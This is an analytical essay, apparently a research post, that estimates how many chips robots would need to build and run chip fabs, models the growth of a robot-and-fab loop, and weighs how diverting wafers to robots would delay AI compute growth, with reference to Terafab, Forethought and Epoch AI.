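| Kumamoto, two fabs as planned in 2024 | 3,400 | 100,000 | 680 |
| TSMC worldwide | 83,825 | about 1.4 million | about 1,200 |

The comparison exaggerates Arizona's disadvantage. TSMC hires in Arizona before later fabs open, while the Kumamoto plan was mostly for older nodes, which need fewer processing steps. The worldwide figure also includes many older fabs, though it counts researchers and office staff too. The calculations below use the higher Arizona numbers.

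Many more people work for the suppliers. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, the largest makers of fab equipment, together employ roughly 135,000. Their specialists also help install the machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to Send More Taiwanese Workers to U.S.* The consultancy Deloitte put the chip industry's direct workforce at more than two million in 2021, but this includes chip designers, whose work needs no robots.

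### From people to robots

A robot can work longer hours than a person but may be slower. The number of robots R that can replace P people is

R = P × h ÷ (H × s)

where h is the number of hours a person works in a year, H the number a robot works, and s the robot's speed as a share of a person's. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A robot that works 20 hours a day on 330 days, with quick battery changes, puts in 6,600. If it works at half a person's speed, it does the work of

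6,600 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000 = 1.65 people

One fab needs about 12,000 people to build it and 5,000 to run it. Replacing all 17,000 would take about 10,300 robots. Half as many would be enough if they worked at full human speed. The assumed working hours and speed are illustrative.

The formula also makes a stronger assumption than any other here, that robots can do every job. TSMC brought specialists from Taiwan to Arizona because too few people on the site had experience with its most advanced equipment, and a robot that can carry pipes can't replace those specialists. If people keep the hardest jobs, fewer robots and therefore fewer chips are needed, but the fab still depends on scarce human workers.

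### How soon the fab repays the chips

At 100 robot processors per wafer, 10,000 robots need 100 wafers. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month produces about 27 an hour, so it would replace those wafers in

100 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 hours

This is quick because the fab makes two wafers a month for every robot that helped to build or run it, and each wafer holds processors for 100 more robots. The fleet would need 2.4 million robots, 240 times as many, to use even a tenth of the fab's output in its first full year.

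The robots' memory takes more silicon than their logic chips. At 96 GB each, 10,000 robots need about 480 DRAM wafers, which a logic fab can't make. A DRAM fab with the same wafer capacity would make them in about 18 hours.

A reasonable first estimate for the whole supply chain is a million robots. At half human speed, they would do the work of 1.65 million people, about 12 times the combined staff of the five equipment makers. Their processors would require 10,000 wafers, or about two weeks of one such fab's output, and their memory would require about 0.2% of a year's DRAM at 2026 capacity. These robots would also supply every other fab, so attributing all their chips to one fab overstates how many it needs.

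Running the AI models in a data centre takes somewhat more wafers than running them on the robots. If seven robots share a B300 accelerator, 10,000 robots need about 1,430 accelerators, which take almost as many logic wafers as 10,000 Thors. The table also includes the local chip that each robot still needs, assumed for illustration to be a leading-edge chip of 100 mm² with 16 GB of memory. It counts the accelerators' HBM as taking three times the wafer area of the same amount of ordinary DRAM.

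| | All computing on board | Seven robots per B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers for 10,000 robots | 100 | 116 |
| DRAM wafers for 10,000 robots | 480 | 700 |
| Logic wafers for 1 million robots | 10,000 | 11,600 |
| One fab's output for 1 million robots | 15 days | 18 days |
| Share of a year's DRAM for 1 million robots | 0.2% | 0.3% |

If the work requires responses so fast that each B300 can serve only one robot, 10,000 robots need about 700 logic wafers. One fab would still make these in just over a day, though the robots would also need 4,400 DRAM wafers.

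### Slower robots and shorter lives

The robots could be much worse than assumed. A robot ten times slower would work at a twentieth of a person's speed, and the site would need 100,000 of them. Robots might also wear out quickly amid dust, rain and heavy loads. If construction takes three years and each robot lasts only one year, the owner has to buy three sets. The next table shows the effects of these changes on a single fab, along with the effect of using the larger estimate of Thor's die size.

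| Assumption | Robots used | Logic wafers | DRAM wafers | Time for one fab to make the logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10,000 | 100 | 480 | 3.7 hours |
| Robots last one year | 30,000 | 300 | 1,440 | 11 hours |
| Ten times slower | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 1.5 days |
| Ten times slower and last one year | 300,000 | 3,000 | 14,400 | 4.6 days |
| The same, with a 780 mm² die | 300,000 | 9,900 | 14,400 | 15 days |

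Even the worst case here uses only half a month's output from a fab that should run for decades. After construction, replacing the roughly 30,000 robots that run the fab would take only about 300 of its 240,000 logic wafers a year, even if they were this slow and short-lived.

Robots that were slow and wore out quickly would become too expensive long before they used too many chips. A robot that works at a twentieth of human speed and lasts a year does the equivalent of 330 hours of human work. At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour, that work is worth $16,500, far less than the average 2025 humanoid price of $42,000 given by Goldman Sachs. A builder would hire people instead, if it could find them.

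### Closure and the wider supply chain

Robots that build a fab still depend on machines and materials from elsewhere. The literature on self-replicating machines has a term for this problem. In the summer of 1980, NASA held a study that included a design for a factory on the Moon that could build a copy of itself. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, which Robert Freitas edited with William Gilbreath, discusses the factory's closure, or how much of what it needs it can make itself. For parts, closure can be written as

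C = parts the system makes ÷ all the parts it needs

Freitas and Ralph Merkle later wrote a survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Researchers call the imported parts "vitamins", because a system needs them in small amounts but can't make them. Computer chips are the classic example, because they are light enough to ship from Earth, while a factory that makes them is huge and complicated.

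A factory with high closure may still be unable to finish a single robot without imported chips. If the chips in a 68 kg humanoid weigh 300 g (an illustrative figure), a factory that makes everything else has a closure of 99.6% by weight. By cost, its closure is only about 90%, since chips make up about a tenth of a humanoid's parts cost. If the factory receives 10,000 wafers' worth of processors a year, it can build at most a million robots a year, however many workers it has.

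Adding a fab lets the system make its own processors, but the fab also needs vitamins (parts the system can't make itself), such as ASML's lithography machines and the mirrors inside them. The analyst Stacy Rasgon expects a new customer to wait a couple of years for an ASML machine (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). Adding robots at the fab's building site can't shorten that wait, but robots working at ASML and its suppliers might. Other robots would then have to make those suppliers' tools, mine their metals and generate their electricity. Each step raises closure, the share of its own parts that the system makes, but adds robots to the fleet.

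Chips' share of world spending gives a rough upper limit on the number of workers in this chain. Chip sales in 2025 were about $800 billion, or 0.7% of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion. If chips also accounted for 0.7% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, about 25 million people would work directly or indirectly on chips, including miners and power-plant staff. The true number is probably much lower, because a large part of chip revenue is profit and people in this industry earn far more than average. Replacing all 25 million would take about 15 million robots working at half human speed.

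This fleet would supply the whole chip industry, so we compare its needs with the industry's total output. The table gives the share of that output needed each year to replace worn-out robots once the fleet is complete. It uses the same totals as before, 3.6 million leading-edge wafers (an illustrative figure) and 45 exabytes of DRAM a year.

| Fleet | Each robot lasts five years | Each robot lasts one year |
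|---|---|---|
| 15 million robots at half human speed | 0.8% of logic, 0.6% of DRAM | 4% of logic, 3% of DRAM |
| 150 million robots, ten times slower | 8% of logic, 6% of DRAM | 42% of logic, 32% of DRAM |

Chips become a serious obstacle only if the supply chain is this wide and the robots are both very slow and short-lived. Robots that poor would cost more than their work is worth, so nobody would build 150 million of them. Precision gearboxes are a tighter limit. At the world's present output, making enough for 15 million humanoids would take 30 years, and making enough for one million would take two.

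### Chips for the first robots

Once a fab is running, it needs only hours to make as many chips as its robots contain. But TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years to reach volume production, and making the processors, then assembling and testing the robots, takes several more months. Robots that start work when construction begins therefore need their chips about four years before the new fab can replace those chips.

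Existing fabs have to supply these chips. The processors for 10,000 robots would take only about 0.003% of a year's leading-edge wafers, and their memory about 0.002% of a year's DRAM. Even at $30 a gigabyte, the memory would cost about $29 million. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 facilities in Arizona, or about $22 billion each, so a fab owner could easily outbid most other buyers for the memory. The owner can also order years ahead, because it knows when construction will start.

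A million robots would still take well under 1% of either, but in a year of shortage that is enough to affect other buyers slightly. Those wafers could otherwise have become accelerators that ran throughout the four years.

Some evidence suggests that extra workers would speed up fab construction. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, named the number of available construction workers as one of the physical limits on the Arizona expansion, according to The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026). TSMC is also building 13 fabs in Taiwan. But Wccftech reports that the first Arizona fab was delayed by a year mainly because its machines were difficult to install, so general labourers alone might not have saved much time.

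### Musk's plan for Terafab

According to SiliconANGLE and Electrek, Musk said in March 2026 that millions of Optimus robots would help build and run Terafab. No Optimus has yet been shown building or running a fab. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the official announcement of the plant's first phase, the project will create 3,000 jobs, including jobs for engineers, technicians and plant operators.

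Judging by labour counts, Terafab would need fewer than "millions" of robots. At its full planned scale of a million wafers a month, it would equal 50 fabs the size of the first one in Arizona. Building all 50 at once and then running them would take about 850,000 people, or roughly half a million robots at half human speed. Terafab would need two million robots only if they worked at about an eighth of human speed, or if many of them worked for its suppliers.

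Once Terafab was running, a shortage of chips would not stop the plan. Two million robots would need 20,000 logic wafers, about two days of Terafab's planned logic output, and 96,000 DRAM wafers, about four days of its planned memory output. But the robots' gearboxes would take four years to make at the current world production rate.

The schedule is a bigger problem. Rumage reports that Musk said in March, "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips." If Optimus needed Terafab's chips, it could not help to build the plant that makes them. A few thousand robots can use AI5 processors from Samsung and TSMC, but the robots will arrive late. Construction of the first phase has already begun, and Musk expects a useful Optimus only about a year before his target date for volume production at Terafab. Even if Tesla meets both dates, Optimus will have at most about a year to work on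 the first phase, and people will already have put up much of the building by then. The robots could do more in the later phases, which have no firm dates.

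## How dividing chip output changes the speed of the loop

A fab needs only hours of production to replace the chips in the robots that built it, but those robots take years to build it. In the meantime, AI companies can't use the wafers that went into the robots. A small growth model can show how much the loop's speed depends on the robots' share of chips compared with other factors, such as fab construction time.

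### A model of robots and fabs

In the model, robot makers receive a fixed share of the wafers that fabs produce. The more wafers they get, the more robots they build each year, while some older robots wear out. A fixed share of the working robots builds fabs, which start to produce wafers after a delay.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Working robots | – |
| F | Fab capacity, in wafers a year | – |
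| s | Robots' share of chip output | 0.1 |
| a | Share of robots that build fabs | 0.1 |
| c | Wafers per robot | 0.01 |
| ℓ | Robot-years of work per wafer of yearly capacity | 1/12 |
| δ | Share of robots lost each year | 0.2 |
| τ | Delay between the robots' work and the first wafers | 2 years |

Robot makers get sF wafers a year, which is enough for sF/c new robots, and they lose δR old ones. The fab builders number aR, and each adds 1/ℓ wafers of yearly capacity for every year of work. The capacity that opens today depends on how many robots were working τ years ago:

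dR/dt = sF/c − δR

dF/dt = (a/ℓ) × R(t − τ)

If the loop runs for long enough, robots and fabs settle into growing at the same steady rate g, so both are proportional to e^(gt). Their rates of change are then gR and gF, and the number of robots τ years ago was R × e^(−gτ). Substituting these gives

(g + δ)R = sF/c

gF = (a/ℓ) × R × e^(−gτ)

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling R and F leaves

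g(g + δ) = (s·a/(c·ℓ)) × e^(−gτ)

The left side rises with g and the right side falls, so exactly one positive growth rate satisfies the equation. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g.

### A worked example

The value of c includes only the robot's processor. A value of 12 for 1/ℓ means that one robot working for a year adds capacity for 12 wafers a year. This is close to the estimate for Arizona, where about 7,300 robots at half human speed could replace the 12,000 builders. If they worked for three years on a fab that makes 240,000 wafers a year, each robot-year would add capacity for 11 wafers a year. The other values are illustrative.

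With these numbers, s·a/(c·ℓ) is 0.1 × 0.1 × 12 ÷ 0.01 = 12, and the equation becomes

g(g + 0.2) = 12e^(−2g)

At g = 1.08 both sides equal about 1.38, so the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ 1.08 = 0.64 years, or 7.7 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.08 | 7.7 months |
| Robots get half the share of chips (s = 0.05) | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
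| Fabs open after one year instead of two | 1.52 | 5.5 months |
| Fabs open after four years | 0.72 | 11.5 months |
| Robots last one year on average instead of five | 0.94 | 8.8 months |
| Wafers for 96 GB of memory included (c = 0.058) | 0.65 | 12.7 months |
| Each fab takes 100 times as much work | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

Halving the robots' share of chips, s, lengthens the doubling time by a fifth, while halving the construction time shortens it by more than a quarter. Without delay or wear, growth would be proportional to the square root of s, so half the chips would mean 29% slower growth. With a two-year delay and some wear, growth slows by only 17%, because most of each cycle is spent waiting for the fab, however many robots there are.

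The shares s and a appear in the equation only as a product. A robot industry that lost half its chips could therefore keep the loop at the same speed by doubling the share of its robots assigned to fabs. If every robot built fabs, 1% of chip output would give the same growth as 10% would if a tenth of the robots built them. Nearly all the robots in Musk's forecasts would work elsewhere, so s could be large and still speed up the loop only a little.

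The doubling times are not forecasts, because the model leaves out machines, materials and energy. At a growth rate of 1.08, capacity almost triples every year, while ASML plans to increase its yearly output of standard EUV machines by only about 30% a year from 2026 to 2028. The steady rate also assumes that the loop has been running for a long time and requires about eight robots for every wafer of yearly capacity. At the illustrative 3.6 million leading-edge wafers a year, that is 28 million robots, compared with the roughly 16,000 humanoids built worldwide in 2025. Only the comparison between the rows is informative, and it also depends on what limits growth.

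The last row of the table shows why. If robots also have to make the machines and materials, a fab takes far more labour, and each robot adds much less capacity. Halving the robots' chips then lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 to 5.1 years, or by almost half. Differentiating the equation gives the general rule. A 1% increase in s raises the growth rate by about

1 ÷ (1 + g/(g + δ) + gτ) per cent

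which is 0.25% in the original example and 0.53% in the last row. The division of chips therefore matters more in the slow loop, where the two-year wait is a little over half the doubling time. In the original example, the wait is about three times as long as the doubling time.

### When lithography fixes the output

Adding robots to a building site does not increase chip output if the finished clean room has no lithography machines. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the main limit around 2028, soon after Musk's date for a useful Optimus. Robots could therefore become good at construction at about the time it stops being the main limit.

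If the supply of machines fixes F, the second equation of the model no longer applies. The number of robots then rises until yearly production only replaces the robots that wear out:

R = sF ÷ (cδ)

With F at 3.6 million wafers a year and the other values from the example, the fleet would stop growing at 180 million robots. Halving s would halve the fleet and free 180,000 wafers a year, enough for about 2.6 million accelerators the size of a B300 if both dies in each had to be flawless. Robots and AI would be sharing a fixed total, so a wafer given to one would be permanently lost to the other.

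The same is true if the number of machines grows at a rate that robots can't influence. If ASML's output allowed capacity to grow by 30% a year, robots and accelerators would both eventually grow at that rate, whatever the value of s. Robots could raise the rate only by working for ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. The loop would then run again, but with much more labour per fab and a longer delay.

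### How far AI falls behind

Suppose the amount of AI computing grows by a factor G each year, and AI companies permanently lose a share x of the chips they would have received. They reach any given amount of computing after a delay of D years, when growth has made up for the loss:

(1 − x) × G^D = 1

D = ln(1/(1 − x)) ÷ ln G

At threefold annual growth, a loss of 10% causes a delay of 0.105 ÷ 1.099 = 0.096 years, or five weeks. The delay stays at five weeks as long as the share lost and the growth rate don't change.

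Threefold growth fits 2025, when the world's stock of AI computing tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI has put its average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. Growth now seems somewhat slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. At 2.5-fold growth, losing 10% of chip output causes a six-week delay.

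Growth in total chip capacity depends on how it is measured, because a chip's value depends on the work it does. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares computing speed with the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the same estimate, says it covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 and compares them with the total a year earlier. Peak speed with eight-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold, and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1). The agent measure also counts memory size, memory speed and the links between chips.

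At 4.6-fold annual growth, a 10% loss causes a delay of less than four weeks. But that rate is unlikely to last. The switch from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised the calculated capacity per chip eightfold, while the next switch, to Rubin, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. In a test with one large model, the GB300 also achieved only about half its calculated capacity. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore safer for a comparison with wafers.

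Individual companies can grow faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, computing power roughly quadrupled each year while power use tripled. A company growing at that rate would lose about four weeks.

The next table includes the case in which fabs can't increase their output at all. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a factor of 1.6 from additional chips and another 1.6 from better ones. If the number of chips stops growing, only the 1.6-fold annual growth from better chips remains. With a fixed number of wafers, growth may be even slower, since some newer chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon.

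| Share of AI's chips lost | Fixed number of chips (1.6-fold growth) | 2.5-fold growth | Threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 days | 4 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 30% | 40 weeks | 20 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 50% | 77 weeks | 39 weeks | 33 weeks |

A loss of chips therefore delays AI about twice as long when lithography is the limit. The full delay builds up over time. After a year of 2.6-fold growth, 62% of all AI computing capacity is less than a year old, so a cut in new deliveries would affect most of that capacity within a year.

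These shares are fractions of the chips AI would have received, not of total chip output. If AI buyers had 60% of leading-edge wafers and robots took 10% of the total, all from AI's share, AI would lose a sixth of its supply, a delay of about ten weeks at 2.5-fold growth. In practice, phone and computer makers would probably lose some of those wafers. A million robots a year would take about 0.3% of leading-edge wafers, and even if all of those came from AI's share, the delay would be about two days.

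ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar argument about AI companies that give up computing power to slow their own progress. Each step in AI capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

Putting a wafer into robots during a compute shortage would cost AI companies a lot of revenue, even if it delayed their research by only a few days. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scarcity has raised the price of even old accelerators. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and he has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for chips that were about two years old.

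### When robots repay the chips

AI can eventually gain from giving chips to robots, because robots build fabs that make accelerators too. Suppose the loop in the original example has been growing steadily with 5% of chips going to robots, and that share then rises to 10%. All other chips go into accelerators that never wear out. For the first two years, AI gets 5% fewer chips and total chip output doesn't change, because robots made before the switch built all the fabs that open in that time.

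The fabs built by the extra robots begin to open after two years. Solving the two equations over time shows that AI's yearly chip supply catches up with what it would have been without those robots after about 2.4 years. The total number of accelerators ever made catches up after about 2.9 years, and from then on AI has more chips than it would have had. If each fab takes 100 times as much work, the yearly supply catches up after 3.8 years and the total after 5.7. If lithography holds chip output fixed, AI never catches up.

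An AI company that expects a decisive advance within two years would therefore lose if more of the chip output went to robots, while one planning for the 2030s could gain. The second company may not capture that gain, though, because its competitors can also buy chips from the new fabs.

AI research also improves robots, so moving chips from data centres into robots slows that improvement. Raising the robots' share of chips from 5% to 10% sets AI back by about three weeks at 2.5-fold annual growth. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If robot technology also fell three weeks behind, robots would be 1–4% less efficient than they would otherwise have been, but robot makers could build twice as many. For robots that can already do the work, doubling their number matters far more than the lost efficiency.

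The result is different if robot skill depends very strongly on AI computing. Suppose the capacity a robot adds in a year is proportional to AI's share of chips raised to a power β, so that the loop's speed depends on

s × (1 − s)^β

The loop grows fastest when robots get a share s = 1/(1 + β) of all chips. With β = 1, that share is half. A share of 10% would be best only with β = 9, which means that a 1% cut in AI's chips makes robots about 9% less productive. Nobody has measured β, but a value that high seems implausible for robots that already work well.

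It is much more plausible for robots that don't work yet. If a robot can't install a pipe or align a machine, 1/ℓ is close to zero, and doubling the number of robots adds almost nothing to fab capacity. Research to make the robots useful then matters more than building more of them, apart from those needed to collect training data. Most humanoids in 2026 can't yet do this kind of work, so for now giving them a larger share of chips would slow AI research a little without speeding up fab construction.

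### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's 2025 note divides the growth of physical production into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones that watch them work and give advice. Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again, about a tenfold gain in total. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products.

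The first stage uses many chips in data centres and phones but hardly any in robots. If Forethought is right about the order, AI should get most of the chips early on, since it could help human workers build fabs faster before robots are ready. But a tenfold gain at a fab site seems unlikely, because TSMC already manages its projects closely and its Arizona fab was late mainly because the machines were difficult to install.

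For the second stage, Forethought notes that the world's robots took six years to double most recently. Its estimate of about a year for self-replicating robots rests partly on the value of what factories produce and partly on how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. The calculation for the humanoid has four steps:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is as good as the most productive people could do six times as much, worth $240,000.
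2. At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.
3. That cost assumes existing factories, whose owners might spread the construction cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, which makes this part of the cost ten times higher. Building them in a hurry costs extra too. Forethought therefore lengthens the doubling time to one to two years.
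4. AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. If those salaries are half the cost, the doubling time falls to about a year or less.

Forethought has less confidence in this second method, and concludes in an appendix that real doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years". Both estimates count chips only as part of the robot's price, as if more money could always buy more of them. When every production line is full, a higher price only takes chips away from another buyer until new fabs open. Because the estimates ignore this limit, chips hardly matter in them. If $3,550 worth of chips became ten times as expensive, the robot would cost about $132,000 and pay for itself in 6.6 months instead of five.

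This omission matters more as growth speeds up. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. Suppose a million robots double once a year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. There would be 8 million robots after three years, 64 million after four and a half, and 512 million nine months later. Processors for the robots added in those last nine months would require about 4.5 million leading-edge wafers, while today's lines make roughly 2.7 million in that time. Forethought does warn that another kind of equipment could hold back growth if its cost falls more slowly. Fabs and lithography machines are obvious candidates.

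Commenters on the note disagreed about whether it was too cautious or too bold. Forethought uses fruit flies and rats to estimate that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, but some commenters thought a superintelligent AI could far outpace these animals. One suggested that AI might grow biological machines, which would not depend on global supply chains. If these machines needed no silicon chips, robots and data centres would no longer compete for wafers, but nobody knows how to build them.

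Others objected that factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would jump if demand jumped. A factory that runs on solar power, for example, can't double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make another set of panels. Another reader doubted the figure Forethought uses for computer chips, which implies their cost halves after only a fifth of a doubling in production. If the cost falls by 20–30% with each doubling, as that reader believes, halving it takes two to three doublings. Chipmaking then wouldn't improve much faster than other industries.

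### The case that AI would hardly speed up chipmaking

Some people who work in fabs doubt that even very capable AI would make chip output grow much faster. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, projects that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14% a year. One fab engineer roughly estimates that an AI doing all office work at ten times human speed would raise this to only 17–18% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoids. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

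The main reason is that much of the work can't be hurried by thinking faster. Engineers raise a new process's yield by running real wafers, finding the defects, changing the settings and trying again. Each run can take months, and a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, so simulations can't replace the runs. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New machines need weeks or months of testing, because some faults appear only after long use. A fab also has to wait for its lithography machines.

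On this view, humanoids would add little to fabs, which already move and process wafers automatically. People mostly maintain and repair the machines, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Training new technicians is also quicker than building millions of robots, since some beginner courses take only eight to ten weeks.

The argument about physical waiting times is strong, and it fits the growth model, in which a longer τ slows the loop more than a smaller s. The 17–18% figure is weaker because it is partly a guess and covers only two to three years. Building one fab takes about that long, so robots would have almost no time to show an effect. The case against robots is also more about running fabs than building them, but TSMC's finance chief names construction workers as one of the limits in Arizona.

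Lithography would be a better test. The engineer would change their mind if ASML's output rose from about 65 EUV machines a year to over 200 within two years. ASML plans for about 110 in 2028, well short of that. The engineer's view doesn't depend on an estimate of the chips inside robots. If robots barely increase fab output, every chip used in a robot for fab work is a loss to AI, but there would be little reason to build many robots for that work.

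### Why Epoch AI sets the loop aside

Denain and Rivière take a position between these two. They exclude robots that build robots from their projections, but expect such robots to become crucial after the first few waves of production, by assembling other robots, building factories faster and producing training data. People run the expansion in their scenario, so their estimates exclude superintelligent planning and Forethought's gains from AI-directed labour.

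Denain and Rivière assume that chips will be available for humanoids and mention chips only as a possible constraint on drones. This assumption is reasonable for the years up to 2030. Gearboxes limit the number of humanoids much sooner than chips do, and at Denain and Rivière's upper plausible figure of 10 million humanoids a year, the processors would take about 3% of leading-edge wafers. Robots bought at the end of 2027 could also hardly help to open a fab before 2030.

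It becomes less safe soon afterwards. Denain and Rivière also extend current trends to 2031 and get about 75 million humanoids, a figure they call much more speculative than those for other robots. If that were one year's production and each robot had 96 GB of memory, the humanoids would take 750,000 leading-edge wafers, or 21% of the illustrative output used here, and 16% of the DRAM that today's lines could make. The same extrapolation gives 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. Most of these now use cheap chips but could need more memory if they ran larger AI models.
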